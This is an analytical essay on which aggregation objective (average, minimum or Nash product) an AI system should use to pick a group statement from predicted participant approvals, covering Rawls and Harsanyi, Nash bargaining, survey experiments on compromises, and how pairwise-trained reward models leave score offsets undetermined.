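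Choosing a statement for a group of five on speed limits hardly ever meets these conditions. The dissenter is one of five, so people can easily estimate their chance of being that person. If everyone has only lukewarm approval for a statement, some may still care about getting one they like more. Getting a statement one dislikes is annoying but rarely intolerable. The choice also need not be final. In the deliberations that Tessler and colleagues describe, participants write critiques of the winning statement, the system drafts revised versions, and the group votes again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, playing safe is usually irrational when people can choose again.

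Rawls's argument also concerns the distribution of primary goods rather than approval. People in the original position want these goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect, which are useful whatever a person's aims. Rawls used the argument from uncertainty mainly to defend equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Even for income, he needed further arguments to justify giving priority to the least advantaged.

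Rawls answered the antibiotic example by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the institutions of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi calls this defence inept. He argues that a country faces the same question when it decides whether its health budget should go first to those who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that it would be strange if moral principles changed once a decision affected more than some number of people. Calling the egalitarian objective for group statements "Rawlsian" therefore gives it less authority than the name suggests, because either Rawls is right and maximin was never meant for a group of five, or Harsanyi is right and the counterexamples count against maximin at every scale.

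### Statements that say "we"

Rawls had other reasons for favouring the worst-off, and one of them suits group statements better. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. Harsanyi's plane crash example therefore does not count against these reasons.

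Rawls calls one of his arguments the strains of commitment. People in the original position must agree in good faith, without planning to back out if things go badly for them. So they must reject any principle that might later demand a sacrifice they could not willingly make, as maximizing the average can. *The Strains of Commitment* treats this argument as independent of whether playing safe is rational. Rawls adds that everyone in a just society must know which principles govern it. People who learn that they are badly off because this made others happier will probably resent the arrangement and stop supporting it.

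A statement that begins "We believe" attributes a belief to all five members and commits them to it. If one member rejects the belief, the attribution is false for that member, however enthusiastic the other four are. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals, not decision theory. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express impersonality, while Rawls's approach expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. Impersonality fits badly with a group statement because it treats the members as interchangeable positions that one might occupy, whereas each member is lending their own name to the text.

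This is the best argument for the minimum, but it supports a threshold. Suppose that 5 on a seven-point scale means "somewhat agree". The model predicts ratings of 5.2 from all five participants for one draft, and four ratings of 7 and one of 5.1 for a bolder draft. The minimum selects the first draft. Yet every member at least somewhat agrees with either draft, so the group can honestly say "we" in both cases, and four people much prefer the bolder one. A rule that follows the argument more closely would discard every draft that any member would reject, then pick the one with the highest average from the rest. Rawls made a similar allowance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, playing safe is not rational even in the original position if the alternative is to maximise average utility while guaranteeing liberties, opportunities and a social minimum.

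When no draft passes the threshold, maximizing the minimum still selects the one whose least satisfied reader rejects it least strongly. Publishing that draft as the group's shared view would misrepresent that reader. It would be more honest to write "most of us" and record the disagreement, or to report that the group found no common position.

How much a false "we" matters depends on how the statement is used. Most of these statements bind nobody. DeepMind's participants rated theirs and moved on to the next question, so they faced almost no strain of commitment. The strain is greater when a union adopts the text as its bargaining position, neighbours sign it as a settlement, or a government treats it as the view of everyone consulted. Dissenters may also have other protections, such as a chance to critique the draft. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's group statements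 at first reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but gave minority views more weight than their share of the group after participants had submitted critiques. A designer who already includes a round of critique may have less need for an objective that favours dissenters.

### The product as a bargain

The case for the product comes from a theory of bargaining that John Nash published in 1950. Two people can each gain by reaching an agreement, and if they fail, both are left with a fallback called the disagreement point. Nash asked which agreement they would reach if it had to satisfy four conditions:

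- No other attainable agreement is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- If the two are in the same position, they gain equally.
- Changing the units in which one person's utility is expressed makes no difference.
- Removing agreements that they would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

The only solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains over the fallback. The proof is short. Write $x$ and $y$ for the two gains, take the attainable agreement with the largest product $xy$, and choose units so that this agreement becomes $(1,1)$. Now suppose that some other attainable agreement had $x+y>2$. The two people could agree on a lottery that gives them this one with a small probability $t$ and $(1,1)$ otherwise. The product of their expected gains would be

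$$\bigl(1+t(x-1)\bigr)\bigl(1+t(y-1)\bigr) = 1 + t(x+y-2) + t^2(x-1)(y-1),$$

which is above 1 when $t$ is small enough. That is impossible, because $(1,1)$ has the largest product. So every attainable agreement lies on or below the line $x+y=2$. If everything below that line were attainable, the two people would be in the same position, and equal gains with nothing wasted would mean $(1,1)$. Some of those agreements are not in fact attainable, but removing them makes no difference, so the answer is still $(1,1)$.

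The proof depends on lotteries. If the group has to publish one draft from a fixed list, the step with $t$ fails. For example, if the only two drafts have gains of $(1,1)$ and $(3, 0.3)$, the first has the larger product even though the second has the larger sum (3.3 against 2). Without lotteries, Nash's four conditions no longer prove that the group should maximize the product, although doing so may still be a sensible rule. This fits with Blair and Larson's decision to use the product only when the outcome may be a lottery over statements.

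The disagreement point carries over more naturally, because a group that can't agree issues no joint statement. Taken literally, though, bargaining gives everyone a veto, since nobody would accept a draft they consider worse than no statement. A product of predicted approvals contains no such veto unless zero approval marks the point at which a participant would rather have no statement. Bargaining also favors members who would be content without a joint statement, because they can hold out for concessions from members who need one. It isn't obvious that a fair procedure should copy this.

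In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned Nash's solution into a social welfare function. They measured each person's welfare relative to a state as bad as any imaginable for everyone, rather than to the outcome if talks fail, so nobody gains from having a strong fallback. But Ng (1981) objects in *Bentham or Nash?* that a barely perceptible change for someone with very low welfare can outweigh enormous changes for others. In a group of five, raising one participant's approval from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the product. The product therefore rises even if approval among the other four drops from 0.90 to 0.76 each, although the participant who gains would still almost certainly reject the statement.

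### What people choose as the best compromise

The product has weaker philosophical support than the average or the minimum, but it did well when Moore and colleagues asked people to judge compromises. Participants read that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals that would affect three groups of 33 people each. Depending on the version, the proposals would shorten the wait for an appointment, shorten the journey to it, lower the cost of a visit or lengthen people's lives. Participants saw what each group would gain from each proposal and picked the "best compromise".

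In the main set of scenarios, every gain was 1, 51 or 101. In one scenario, the three groups would gain 51, 1 and 1 under the first proposal, 1, 101 and 101 under the second, and 51 each under the third. The second proposal has the largest sum, 203 against 153 for the equal split, but the equal split has the largest product, 132,651 against 10,201 for the second proposal.

The researchers designed two charts to help participants understand the numbers. The area chart showed each gain as a bar, so the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area. The volume chart showed each proposal as a box whose length, width and height were the three groups' gains, so the proposal with the largest product had the largest volume. Some participants saw one chart, some saw both and some saw only the text, with 102 people in each condition. In each condition, participants gave 216 responses to scenarios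 in which the largest sum and the largest product belonged to different proposals, and 132 to scenarios in which they belonged to the same proposal. The 216 responses came from 18 scenarios, each in four versions, with three people answering each version.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the third proposal | Chose the joint favourite when the rules agreed |
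|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

The product had the most support in every condition. The charts don't seem to have steered people towards the rules they depicted, since support for the product was highest with the area chart, which illustrates the sum. Answers were much noisier without charts. When both rules favoured the same proposal, people chose it only 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. When the rules favoured different proposals, more people chose the one that neither rule favoured than the one the sum favoured.

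These scenarios can't show that people favour the product in particular. With gains of 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product select different proposals only when one gives 1, 101 and 101 (in some order) and the other gives everyone 51. The first has the higher sum, and the equal split has both the higher product and the higher minimum. In terms of inequality aversion, any $\alpha$ from about 0.47 up to infinity selects the equal split. The answers therefore show that most participants care about inequality at least that much, but not that they care about it as much as the product implies.

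Some participants may simply have looked for equal numbers. Without charts, participants chose the product rule's proposal 54% of the time when it was an equal split and the sum rule selected a different proposal. When both rules selected the same proposal, participants chose it 42% of the time. Language models showed the same pattern more strongly. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, chose the product rule's proposal in 60 to 67 of 72 cases per condition and never chose the sum rule's. When they agreed, it chose the proposal they both selected in only 16 to 26 of 40 cases. GPT-4 could calculate both rules fairly well when asked, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain this.

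Moore and colleagues repeated the study with gains drawn at random from 1 to 101, and participants again favoured the product over the sum. Equal splits are rare in these scenarios, so this result is better evidence for the product itself. The random scenarios are also the only ones that can separate the product from leximin, the tie-breaking version of the minimum, because with gains of 1, 51 and 101 the two rank every possible proposal in the same order. In the pooled data from both sets, participants strongly preferred the product's proposal when it differed from the minimum's.

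The researchers also tested a sum that subtracts a penalty for differences between the groups. They varied the weight of the penalty from 0, which gives the plain sum, to 1, where only inequality counts. Wherever this rule and the product favored different options, participants preferred the product's option. But at weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the two rules favored the same option in every scenario, so a modest penalty for inequality explains the answers in the area-chart condition of the main set as well as the product does.

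The preference for the product matters in practice only if the rules disagree often enough. They seldom did when gains were limited to 1, 51 and 101, which is unsurprising because only one pair of outcomes can then cause a conflict. They disagreed in only 3 of 291 cases in NLPositionality, a dataset that records how people of different backgrounds judge everyday behaviour. Conflicts were much more common in Value Kaleidoscope. In one, Owen wants to send flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name, to patch up the couple's relationship. Ten values are relevant, from loyalty to a friend to the girlfriend's right not to be deceived. Adding up their support favours not sending the flowers, while multiplying it favours sending them.

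### Older experiments and the step to written statements

Moore and colleagues recount that participants in an earlier study by Bruner preferred distributions that maximised total utility to those that did most for the least advantaged, and that Frohlich and colleagues obtained a similar result. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's groups typically wanted to maximise average income once everyone had a guaranteed minimum, which resembles the threshold rule for statements that say "we". Moore and colleagues found only one earlier experiment that compared the sum with the product. In that experiment, Binmore and colleagues found it harder to push participants towards the outcome that maximised the sum than towards the one that maximised the product.

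These results are compatible because the experiments compared different objectives. The older experiments mostly compared the sum with the minimum and found more support for the sum, while Moore and colleagues compared the sum with the product and found more support for the product. Someone with a moderate aversion to inequality could give all of these answers, rejecting the sum when it leaves one group with almost nothing and the minimum when it leaves everyone else much worse off. The wording may matter too. A "best compromise" suggests meeting in the middle, and the instructions for the language models mentioned that several parties might have to accept a slightly worse outcome to balance the group's desires. A question about the best policy might have drawn more support for the sum.

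The participants were also an unusual group. All were adults in the United States who had completed at least 10,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 3,239 people who took a test on reading the charts, only 646 passed. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people elsewhere may judge differently.

The step from health services to written statements is even larger. Participants knew exactly what every group would gain, whereas a system that selects statements has only predictions. Almost any patient would benefit from waiting fifty fewer days, but it is less clear what half a point of approval means. The participants were also advising as outsiders, and none belonged to a group that stood to lose. In a real group, one of the four people satisfied by statement A might agree that 51 each is the best compromise between three groups of patients, but still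 see no reason to give up a statement they like for one that leaves everybody lukewarm.

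## Making predicted approvals comparable between participants

Predicted approvals can only be added across participants if a difference of half a point has a meaning. The DeepMind paper *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* assumes "for simplicity" that preferences are "cardinal and comparable between participants". With cardinal numbers the size of a difference is meaningful, while ordinal numbers only show which of two things ranks higher. The assumption is stronger than the average and the minimum need, but slightly too weak for the product, which also depends on where the scale has its zero.

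### What each objective needs from the numbers

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting, which uses only rankings, to cases where each person's welfare is a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the method, which is to ask which changes to the numbers must leave the group's ranking of the options unchanged. If relabelling a scale can reverse a rule's choice, the rule depends on some feature of that scale, and its users need a reason to trust that feature.

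For the average, add a constant $a_i$ to all of participant $i$'s approvals, a different one for each participant, and multiply everybody's approvals by the same positive number $b$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i + b\,u_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i + b\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i.$$

The first term is the same for every candidate statement, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The average therefore needs a common unit, so that one participant's gain can offset another's loss, but no common zero. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) proved that summing approvals is the only rule that needs no common zero and also meets three ordinary conditions: the strong Pareto principle, anonymity (the ranking doesn't depend on which participant holds which approvals), and independence (the ranking of two statements depends only on participants'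 approvals of those two).

The minimum allows a different set of changes. Applying the same increasing function $\varphi$ to everyone's approvals leaves the winner unchanged, because $\min_i \varphi(u_i) = \varphi(\min_i u_i)$. For example, one can square positive approvals or take their logarithms. But approval levels must be comparable between people, since the rule depends on who is worst off. d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that leximin, the tie-breaking version of the minimum, is the only rule that allows all these changes and satisfies the earlier three conditions plus two more. The first is that people who are indifferent between the options must not affect the result. The second excludes the reverse of leximin, which gives priority to the best-off.

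For the product, multiply each participant's approvals by a positive number $b_i$ of their own:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} b_i u_i = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} b_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i\Bigr).$$

If an approval model halved all of one participant's endorsement probabilities, every candidate's product would also halve, so the product would still choose the same statement, while the average might not. But the product's ranking depends on where zero lies, even when all participants share the same zero. Approvals of 1 and 4 have a smaller product than approvals of 2 and 2.5 (4 against 5), but adding 5 to all four numbers reverses the order (54 against 52.5). d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that knowing people have a common zero, without knowing where it lies, is no more useful than having no comparability at all. One way to fix the zero is to place it at the worst imaginable state, as Kaneko and Nakamura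 do.

| Objective | What must be comparable | Changes that never affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | Gains and losses | A separate constant added for each participant; one positive multiplier for everybody |
| Product (α = 1) | Proportional gains from a fixed zero | A separate positive multiplier for each participant |
| Minimum (α = ∞) | Levels | One increasing function applied to everybody |
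| Other α above 0 | Units and a fixed zero | One positive multiplier for everybody |

The last row shows a drawback of a compromise such as α = 2. The compromise needs a common unit, which the product does not need, and a fixed zero, which neither the average nor the minimum needs. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* derives the whole family from the requirement that multiplying all utilities by the same number should not matter, and restricts it to positive utilities, with zero usually at the lowest feasible level.

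### Why training on pairs leaves the levels open

Pairwise training determines only the differences between one participant's scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the canonical way to build a reward model. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) states that adding any function $C(x)$ of the prompt $x$ to the scores leaves the training objective unchanged. In the DeepMind system, the prompt contains the question and one participant's opinion, so each participant's scores can have a different offset.

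Suppose one approval model predicts that participant 1 scores statement A at 3 and statement B at 1, and that participant 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1.5. A second model is identical except that it predicts scores of 4 and 5.5 for participant 2. The two models lead to different statements, but no amount of pairwise data could favour one over the other, because the gaps are still 2 and 1.5 and so both models predict the same preferences with the same confidence.

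| Rule | A and B, first model | Choice | A and B, second model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of scores | 1.50, 1.25 | A | 3.50, 3.25 | A |
| Minimum of scores | 0, 1 | B | 3, 1 | A |
| Product after a sigmoid | 0.476, 0.598 | B | 0.935, 0.728 | A |
| Average after a sigmoid | 0.726, 0.774 | B | 0.967, 0.863 | A |

The sigmoid turns any score into a number between 0 and 1 so that the results can be multiplied. An offset of 4 is larger than necessary for the example, since the minimum switches to A once participant 2's offset exceeds 1, and the product switches at about 0.85.

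The bottom row shows that the average is unaffected by offsets only when it is computed from the raw scores. Converting the scores to probability-like values first, perhaps to make them easier to read, makes the average depend on the offsets as well.

Training on pairs does not guarantee a common unit either, which is a problem for the raw average. The gap between a participant's scores for two statements is the predicted log-odds that they choose one over the other. A participant predicted to choose the preferred statement 95% of the time has a gap of 2.94, while one predicted to choose it 75% of the time has a gap of 1.10. The first participant then has 2.7 times as much influence on the average, whether or not they care more. Since the model's only input from a participant is a written opinion, the gap partly measures how well that opinion predicts the preference. Someone who writes two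 vague sentences will tend to get smaller gaps, and so have less influence, than someone who writes a clear paragraph, even if both feel equally strongly.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, get around this by assumption. In their model a single number $\beta$ governs how reliably everybody's choices follow their utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. Even so, comparisons from people with different preferences need not reveal which response has the highest average utility. The best possible guarantee is that the average utility of the best fixed choice exceeds that of the learned one by a factor of at most

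$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. It gets worse as people become more consistent. Someone who wavers between two texts shows that they are close, whereas someone who always picks the same one gives no clue to how much better they find it. This is a worst case, in which the system knows nothing useful about the individual users. An approval model that reads each participant's opinion should do better, to the extent that opinions reveal how strongly people feel.

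A trained network may still give scores that are comparable between participants. It uses the same weights for everyone, and a natural way for it to rank statements is to measure how well each fits the participant's opinion. This measure would be high for a participant who agrees with the draft and low for one who doesn't, even though the training loss doesn't require that. But if some feature of an opinion, such as its length or angry tone, raises the scores of all statements equally, the loss doesn't correct this.

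So the levels need checking. The accuracy that Bakker and colleagues report can't be used for this, because it would be the same with any offsets, but their data allow a better test. Before writing an opinion, each participant rated their agreement with the question restated as a position, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." Only about 5% of these ratings were neutral. The approval model could score the same position for every participant, to check whether those who agreed with it get higher scores than those who disagreed. Failing this test would be conclusive, but passing it would be weaker evidence, because levels that are right for a blunt one-line position could be wrong for a paragraph of compromise.

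### The zero of the product

Multiplying raw scores causes problems when some are negative. Two negative scores have a positive product, so a statement that both participants dislike can be strongly recommended. If only one score is negative, the product falls when the other participant likes the statement more. For example, scores of −1 and 5 give a product of −5, but raising the second score to 6 lowers the product to −6.

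The obvious repair is to add a constant $k$ to all the scores so that none is negative, but the size of $k$ affects the choice. For the first model in the example,

$$\text{A: } (3+k)(0+k) = k^2 + 3k, \qquad \text{B: } (1+k)(1.5+k) = k^2 + 2.5k + 1.5,$$

so B wins when $k$ is below 3 and A wins when it is above. An engineer who added 10, to cover the range in Bakker's slides, would get A, by 130 to 126.5. In general, a large $k$ turns the product into something close to the average:

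$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(k+u_i) = k^n\Bigl(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i + \dots\Bigr),$$

where the remaining terms shrink faster than $1/k$. A generous safety margin against negative numbers removes most of the aversion to inequality that was the reason for multiplying.

Exponentiating the scores makes them all positive, so a developer can safely multiply them across participants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind pairwise training, can describe each text by a positive strength $e^{r}$ instead of a score $r$. But the product of the strengths $e^{r_i}$ is $e$ to the power of the sum of the $r_i$, so it ranks the statements exactly as the average of the raw scores does. A developer who used this product as the Nash objective would therefore be using the utilitarian objective.

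Even when participants rate statements on a printed scale, the way the options are numbered can change which statement has the highest product. Suppose five people rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 and another 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher product, 4,802 against 4,500. If the software stores the same answers as 0 to 6, the second has the higher product, 1,600 against 1,296. Numbering the options from 1 puts zero one step below "strongly disagree", but people rarely choose that numbering with fairness in mind.

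In Nash's bargaining theory, each participant's zero is their disagreement point, which here is the value they place on having no joint statement. Suppose participant 1 values that outcome at −2. If participant 2 values it at −0.5, the gains are 5 and 0.5 for A and 3 and 2 for B, so B has the higher product, 6 to 2.5. If participant 2 values it at −8, the gains are 5 and 8 for A and 3 and 9.5 for B, so A has the higher product, 40 to 28.5. Participant 2 prefers B in both cases but gets it only when they mind failure less. A designer who thinks this is unfair should choose a different zero. With endorsement probabilities, zero can mean that the participant is certain to reject the statement, which is similar to Kaneko and Nakamura's choice.

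### Predicting ratings and calibrating scores

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the ratings. Wang and colleagues consider a model that learns from texts labelled good or not good. Applying the sigmoid to its score gives the probability of a "good" label, so the score no longer has a free offset, because shifting it would make the predicted probabilities wrong. For group statements, the label could be whether the participant at least somewhat agreed. DeepMind had the data for this, since each participant in the training rounds rated six statements. The 15 pairs the team formed from those six contain no information that the ratings lack.

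This brings back the problem that people use the scale differently. A participant who never gives more than a 5 will always look dissatisfied, and the minimum will give that person's preferences great weight. Averaging predicted ratings also assumes that the steps of the scale are equally large. Bakker and colleagues evidently doubted that the steps are equal and that participants share a baseline, since the regression they used to analyse their own results assumes neither. Predicting a yes or no avoids the question of step size but treats a grudging 5 like an enthusiastic 7.

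Someone who wants to keep the pairwise model can calibrate it by using ratings held back from training to learn what its scores correspond to. The usual method is to fit one increasing curve that converts a score into a probability of agreement. This doesn't correct the offsets between participants, because applying the same increasing curve to every score leaves the ranking under the minimum unchanged, including its mistakes.

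Calibration has to be checked separately for different kinds of participant. Suppose that among statements with a score of 2, supporters of a lower speed limit agree with 90% and opponents with 60%. The log-odds of those rates are 2.20 and 0.41, so the opponents' scores are about 1.8 too high relative to the supporters'. Subtracting 1.8 from the opponents' scores corrects this difference, but not offsets that vary among the opponents. Correcting those requires each participant to rate at least one text during the session, and if they rate only one, the correction is only as reliable as that answer. Dividing participants into smaller groups requires more ratings.

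Ratings are useful for checking the end result even when training uses only comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues trained on one comparison per person, simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, and then used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. When choices were tailored to overlapping groups of users, the best fixed choice for the worst-served group beat what that group got by a factor of 1.08 on average. Under a standard method that ignored the groups, the factor was 1.28. Comparisons alone would not have been enough to calculate these factors.

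### A reference statement and the log-sigmoid

Subtracting each participant's score for a fixed reference text cancels any offset, because the offset appears in both scores. Suppose the reference in the example is "The group did not reach a shared position" and both participants score it at −1 in the first model. A is then 4 above the reference for participant 1 and 1 above it for participant 2, while B is 2 and 2.5 above it. B has the higher minimum, 2 compared with 1 for A. The same is true in the second model, because participant 2's score for the reference rises by 4 along with the others.

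Subtracting the reference score makes the scores consistent, but the fairness of the result still depends on the reference, because the subtraction treats everyone as equally well off with that text. The restated question would be a bad reference, although DeepMind's participants had already rated it. A supporter might score it at 5 and a compromise at 3, while an opponent might score it at −3 and the compromise at 0. Relative to the reference, the compromise scores −2 for the supporter and 3 for the opponent, so maximizing the minimum would favor the supporter, who likes the compromise but likes the one-sided restatement more. A statement that the group failed to agree is more even-handed, but it is unlike anything the approval model saw in training, so its predicted score may be inaccurate.

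Wang and colleagues go one step further and pass the difference through a sigmoid and a logarithm:

$$v_i = \log \sigma\bigl(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

The sigmoid gives the probability of preferring the text to the reference. They developed this to make an assistant both helpful and harmless, with one reward model for each property, and showed that the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that the text is good in both respects, provided that the two judgements are independent. Put participants in place of properties and the sum becomes

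$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i = \log \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(i \text{ prefers the candidate to the reference}),$$

which is the Nash objective with a definite zero. In one of their examples, a text beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each property and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores add up to the same total for both. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed scores favour the balanced text.

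The transformation also limits the reward for raising the scores of participants who already approve. A small gain in raw score is weighted by $1 - P$, so it counts eight times as much for a participant with $P = 0.2$ as for one with $P = 0.9$. The weight never exceeds 1. Among participants who all find the drafts much worse than the reference, the weights are all close to 1, and the objective behaves like the average of the raw scores. If the reference is so poor that everyone prefers every draft to it, $v_i$ is close to $-e^{-(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})}$, and the objective becomes strongly averse to inequality.

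Raising or lowering the reference score for everybody therefore works much like changing the inequality aversion. In the example, the product picks B when both participants have a reference score of 0. If both reference scores rise by more than about 2.65, the product picks A, as the average does. A designer who treats the reference score as a technical detail may not notice that it determines which statement is picked in such cases.

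Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness they used the 85th percentile of 64 sampled responses to the same prompt, which they recommend as a default. Their transformed rewards gave better results than adding the raw ones, but they were combining two qualities of a response, so this doesn't show whether the method is fair to participants. With 16 drafts, the 85th percentile of a participant's predicted approvals lies near their third favourite, so someone who dislikes all 16 gets a low reference and appears reasonably content with a draft they would reject.

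For raw scores that may be negative, Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe another option, the Kolm–Pollak family:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma u_i}, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

This objective varies smoothly with $\gamma$, approaching the average as $\gamma$ goes to 0 and the minimum as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, and it doesn't need a sigmoid. It allows negative scores, and adding the same constant to everyone's scores doesn't change how it ranks statements, so there is no zero point to choose. But it doesn't protect against offsets that differ between participants. The log-sigmoid objective reduces to the $\gamma = 1$ case when the reference is very poor.

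### Normalising ranges and keeping only ranks

Rescaling each participant's scores so that their least favourite draft gets 0 and their favourite gets 1 removes both the offset and the unit, and requires no new data. With only A and B on the list, however, it also removes how strongly each participant prefers one draft to the other. Participant 1's scores become 1 and 0, participant 2's become 0 and 1, and the drafts tie under all three objectives.

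If we add a draft C that participant 1 scores at 0 and participant 2 at 1, participant 1's rescaled scores are 1 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, and participant 2's are 0, 1 and 0.67. B now wins under every objective. C has no chance of being chosen, but it lowers the bottom of participant 1's scale, which raises B's rescaled score for that participant. An unusually bad draft from a language model can therefore affect the choice between two good ones.

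Rescaling also gives everyone the same range, so a participant who hardly distinguishes between the drafts counts as much as one who finds half of them offensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article mentions two older objections to treating people's best and worst outcomes as equal. Some people have expensive tastes and need a great deal to reach their best outcome, while others have adapted to getting little and are easily satisfied. In a group discussion, these correspond to a member who accepts only complete victory and one who has learned not to expect concessions.

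The product needs only half of the rescaling, the subtraction of each participant's worst score, because it doesn't require a common unit. Sprumont (2018) characterises a Nash-type rule of this kind. Under that rule, adding a draft doesn't change how the others rank, as long as no participant finds it worse than their previous worst. The drawback is that each participant has a veto, since a draft that is anyone's least favourite gets a product of zero. Five participants can eliminate up to five of 16 drafts in this way, which may be tolerable, but they could eliminate every draft on a shortlist of four.

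The most cautious response is to keep only each participant's ranking of the drafts. Rankings don't depend on offsets or units, so they use only what pairwise training supplies, and the Habermas Machine uses them. But Arrow's theorem, as restated by Blackorby and Bossert, implies that no method can always produce a complete and consistent ranking of the options while treating people alike, favouring whatever everyone prefers, judging each pair of options on its own and ignoring all comparisons between people. For example, if three participants rank the drafts A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Election methods resolve such cycles by letting the other drafts influence how any two are ranked.

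Economists mostly regard this as a reason to compare people. But they usually study a planner judging other people's welfare, and d'Aspremont and Gevers explicitly set aside decisions by committees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article calls it plausible to do without such comparisons in voting. A group choosing its own statement is much more like a committee than the population of a planned economy, so using ranks is reasonable.

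Ranks don't distinguish a mild preference from a strong one, which is how A could beat E by four votes to one in the earlier example although the fifth participant's predicted approval of A was only 0.20. If the designers don't trust the model's predicted levels but want to protect the fifth participant, they can ask each participant whether the winning draft may go out in the group's name. A yes or no takes a few seconds and shows whether each participant's approval meets a fixed threshold, which can't be determined from ranks or pairwise training.

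## How one outlier or one wrong prediction changes the choice

A predicted approval of 0.05 may mean that a participant would reject the statement, or that the approval model's prediction is wrong. The score affects the objective the same way in both cases, so an objective that better protects a lone dissenter is usually also more sensitive to a single wrong prediction. Anyone choosing an objective therefore needs to know how much one low score can change the result.

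### A participant who rejects every real statement

Suppose the fifth participant would almost certainly reject the earlier statements A, B and C, with an approval of 0.05 for each. The list also includes an empty statement, such as "Road safety is important and opinions on it differ", to which everyone gives an approval of 0.30.

| Statement | First four participants | Fifth | Average | Minimum | Product |
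|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.05 | **0.75** | 0.05 | **0.0366** |
| B | 0.60 each | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.0065 |
| C | 0.80, 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.0180 |
| Empty | 0.30 each | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.0024 |

Maximizing the minimum selects the empty statement, which nobody is likely to endorse. The fifth participant's predicted approval is 0.25 higher than for A, and each of the others' is at least 0.60 lower. Leximin gives the same result because the statements' lowest approvals don't tie.

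The average and the product both pick A. The fifth participant rates A, B and C equally, so their scores don't affect how either rule ranks the three. This is useful if the scores are a mistake, but if they are real, the participant has no influence on which of the three the group adopts. The product would pick C instead of A only if the participant's score for C were about twice their score for A, for instance 0.11 against 0.05.

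The product is more sensitive to scores very close to zero. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, a 2026 paper on distributing resources with private data, points out that one person with zero welfare makes both the product and the minimum zero. In the example, maximizing the product selects the empty statement once the fifth participant's predicted approval of A falls below about 0.003. An approval model that converts scores into probabilities can easily output 0.003 for someone whose true chance of endorsing the statement is 0.03, so a developer who uses the product should set a lower limit on the predictions, such as 0.02.

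An empty statement probably wouldn't win over a dissenter, either. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measured the ambiguity of a text by how much a varied set of readers disagreed about which concrete cases it permits. In two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support, although the researchers had expected vague wording to help people agree by postponing their disputes. Ambiguity seemed to soften strong agreement without converting opponents. The study used language models as the readers, and it compared existing statements rather than testing what happens when someone makes a particular statement vaguer. Still, if an approval model regularly predicts that dissenters will warm to bland drafts, its users should check those predictions against real ratings before using the minimum to choose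 a statement.

### One wrong prediction

In the original approvals, the fifth participant is at 0.20 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.45 for C. A single wrong prediction for this participant can change the choice. If the model predicts 0.40 instead of 0.60 for B, B's lowest approval drops below C's, and the choice under the minimum changes from B to C. If the model predicts 0.23 instead of 0.20 for A, A's product rises from 0.146 to 0.168, above C's 0.162, and the choice under the product changes from C to A.

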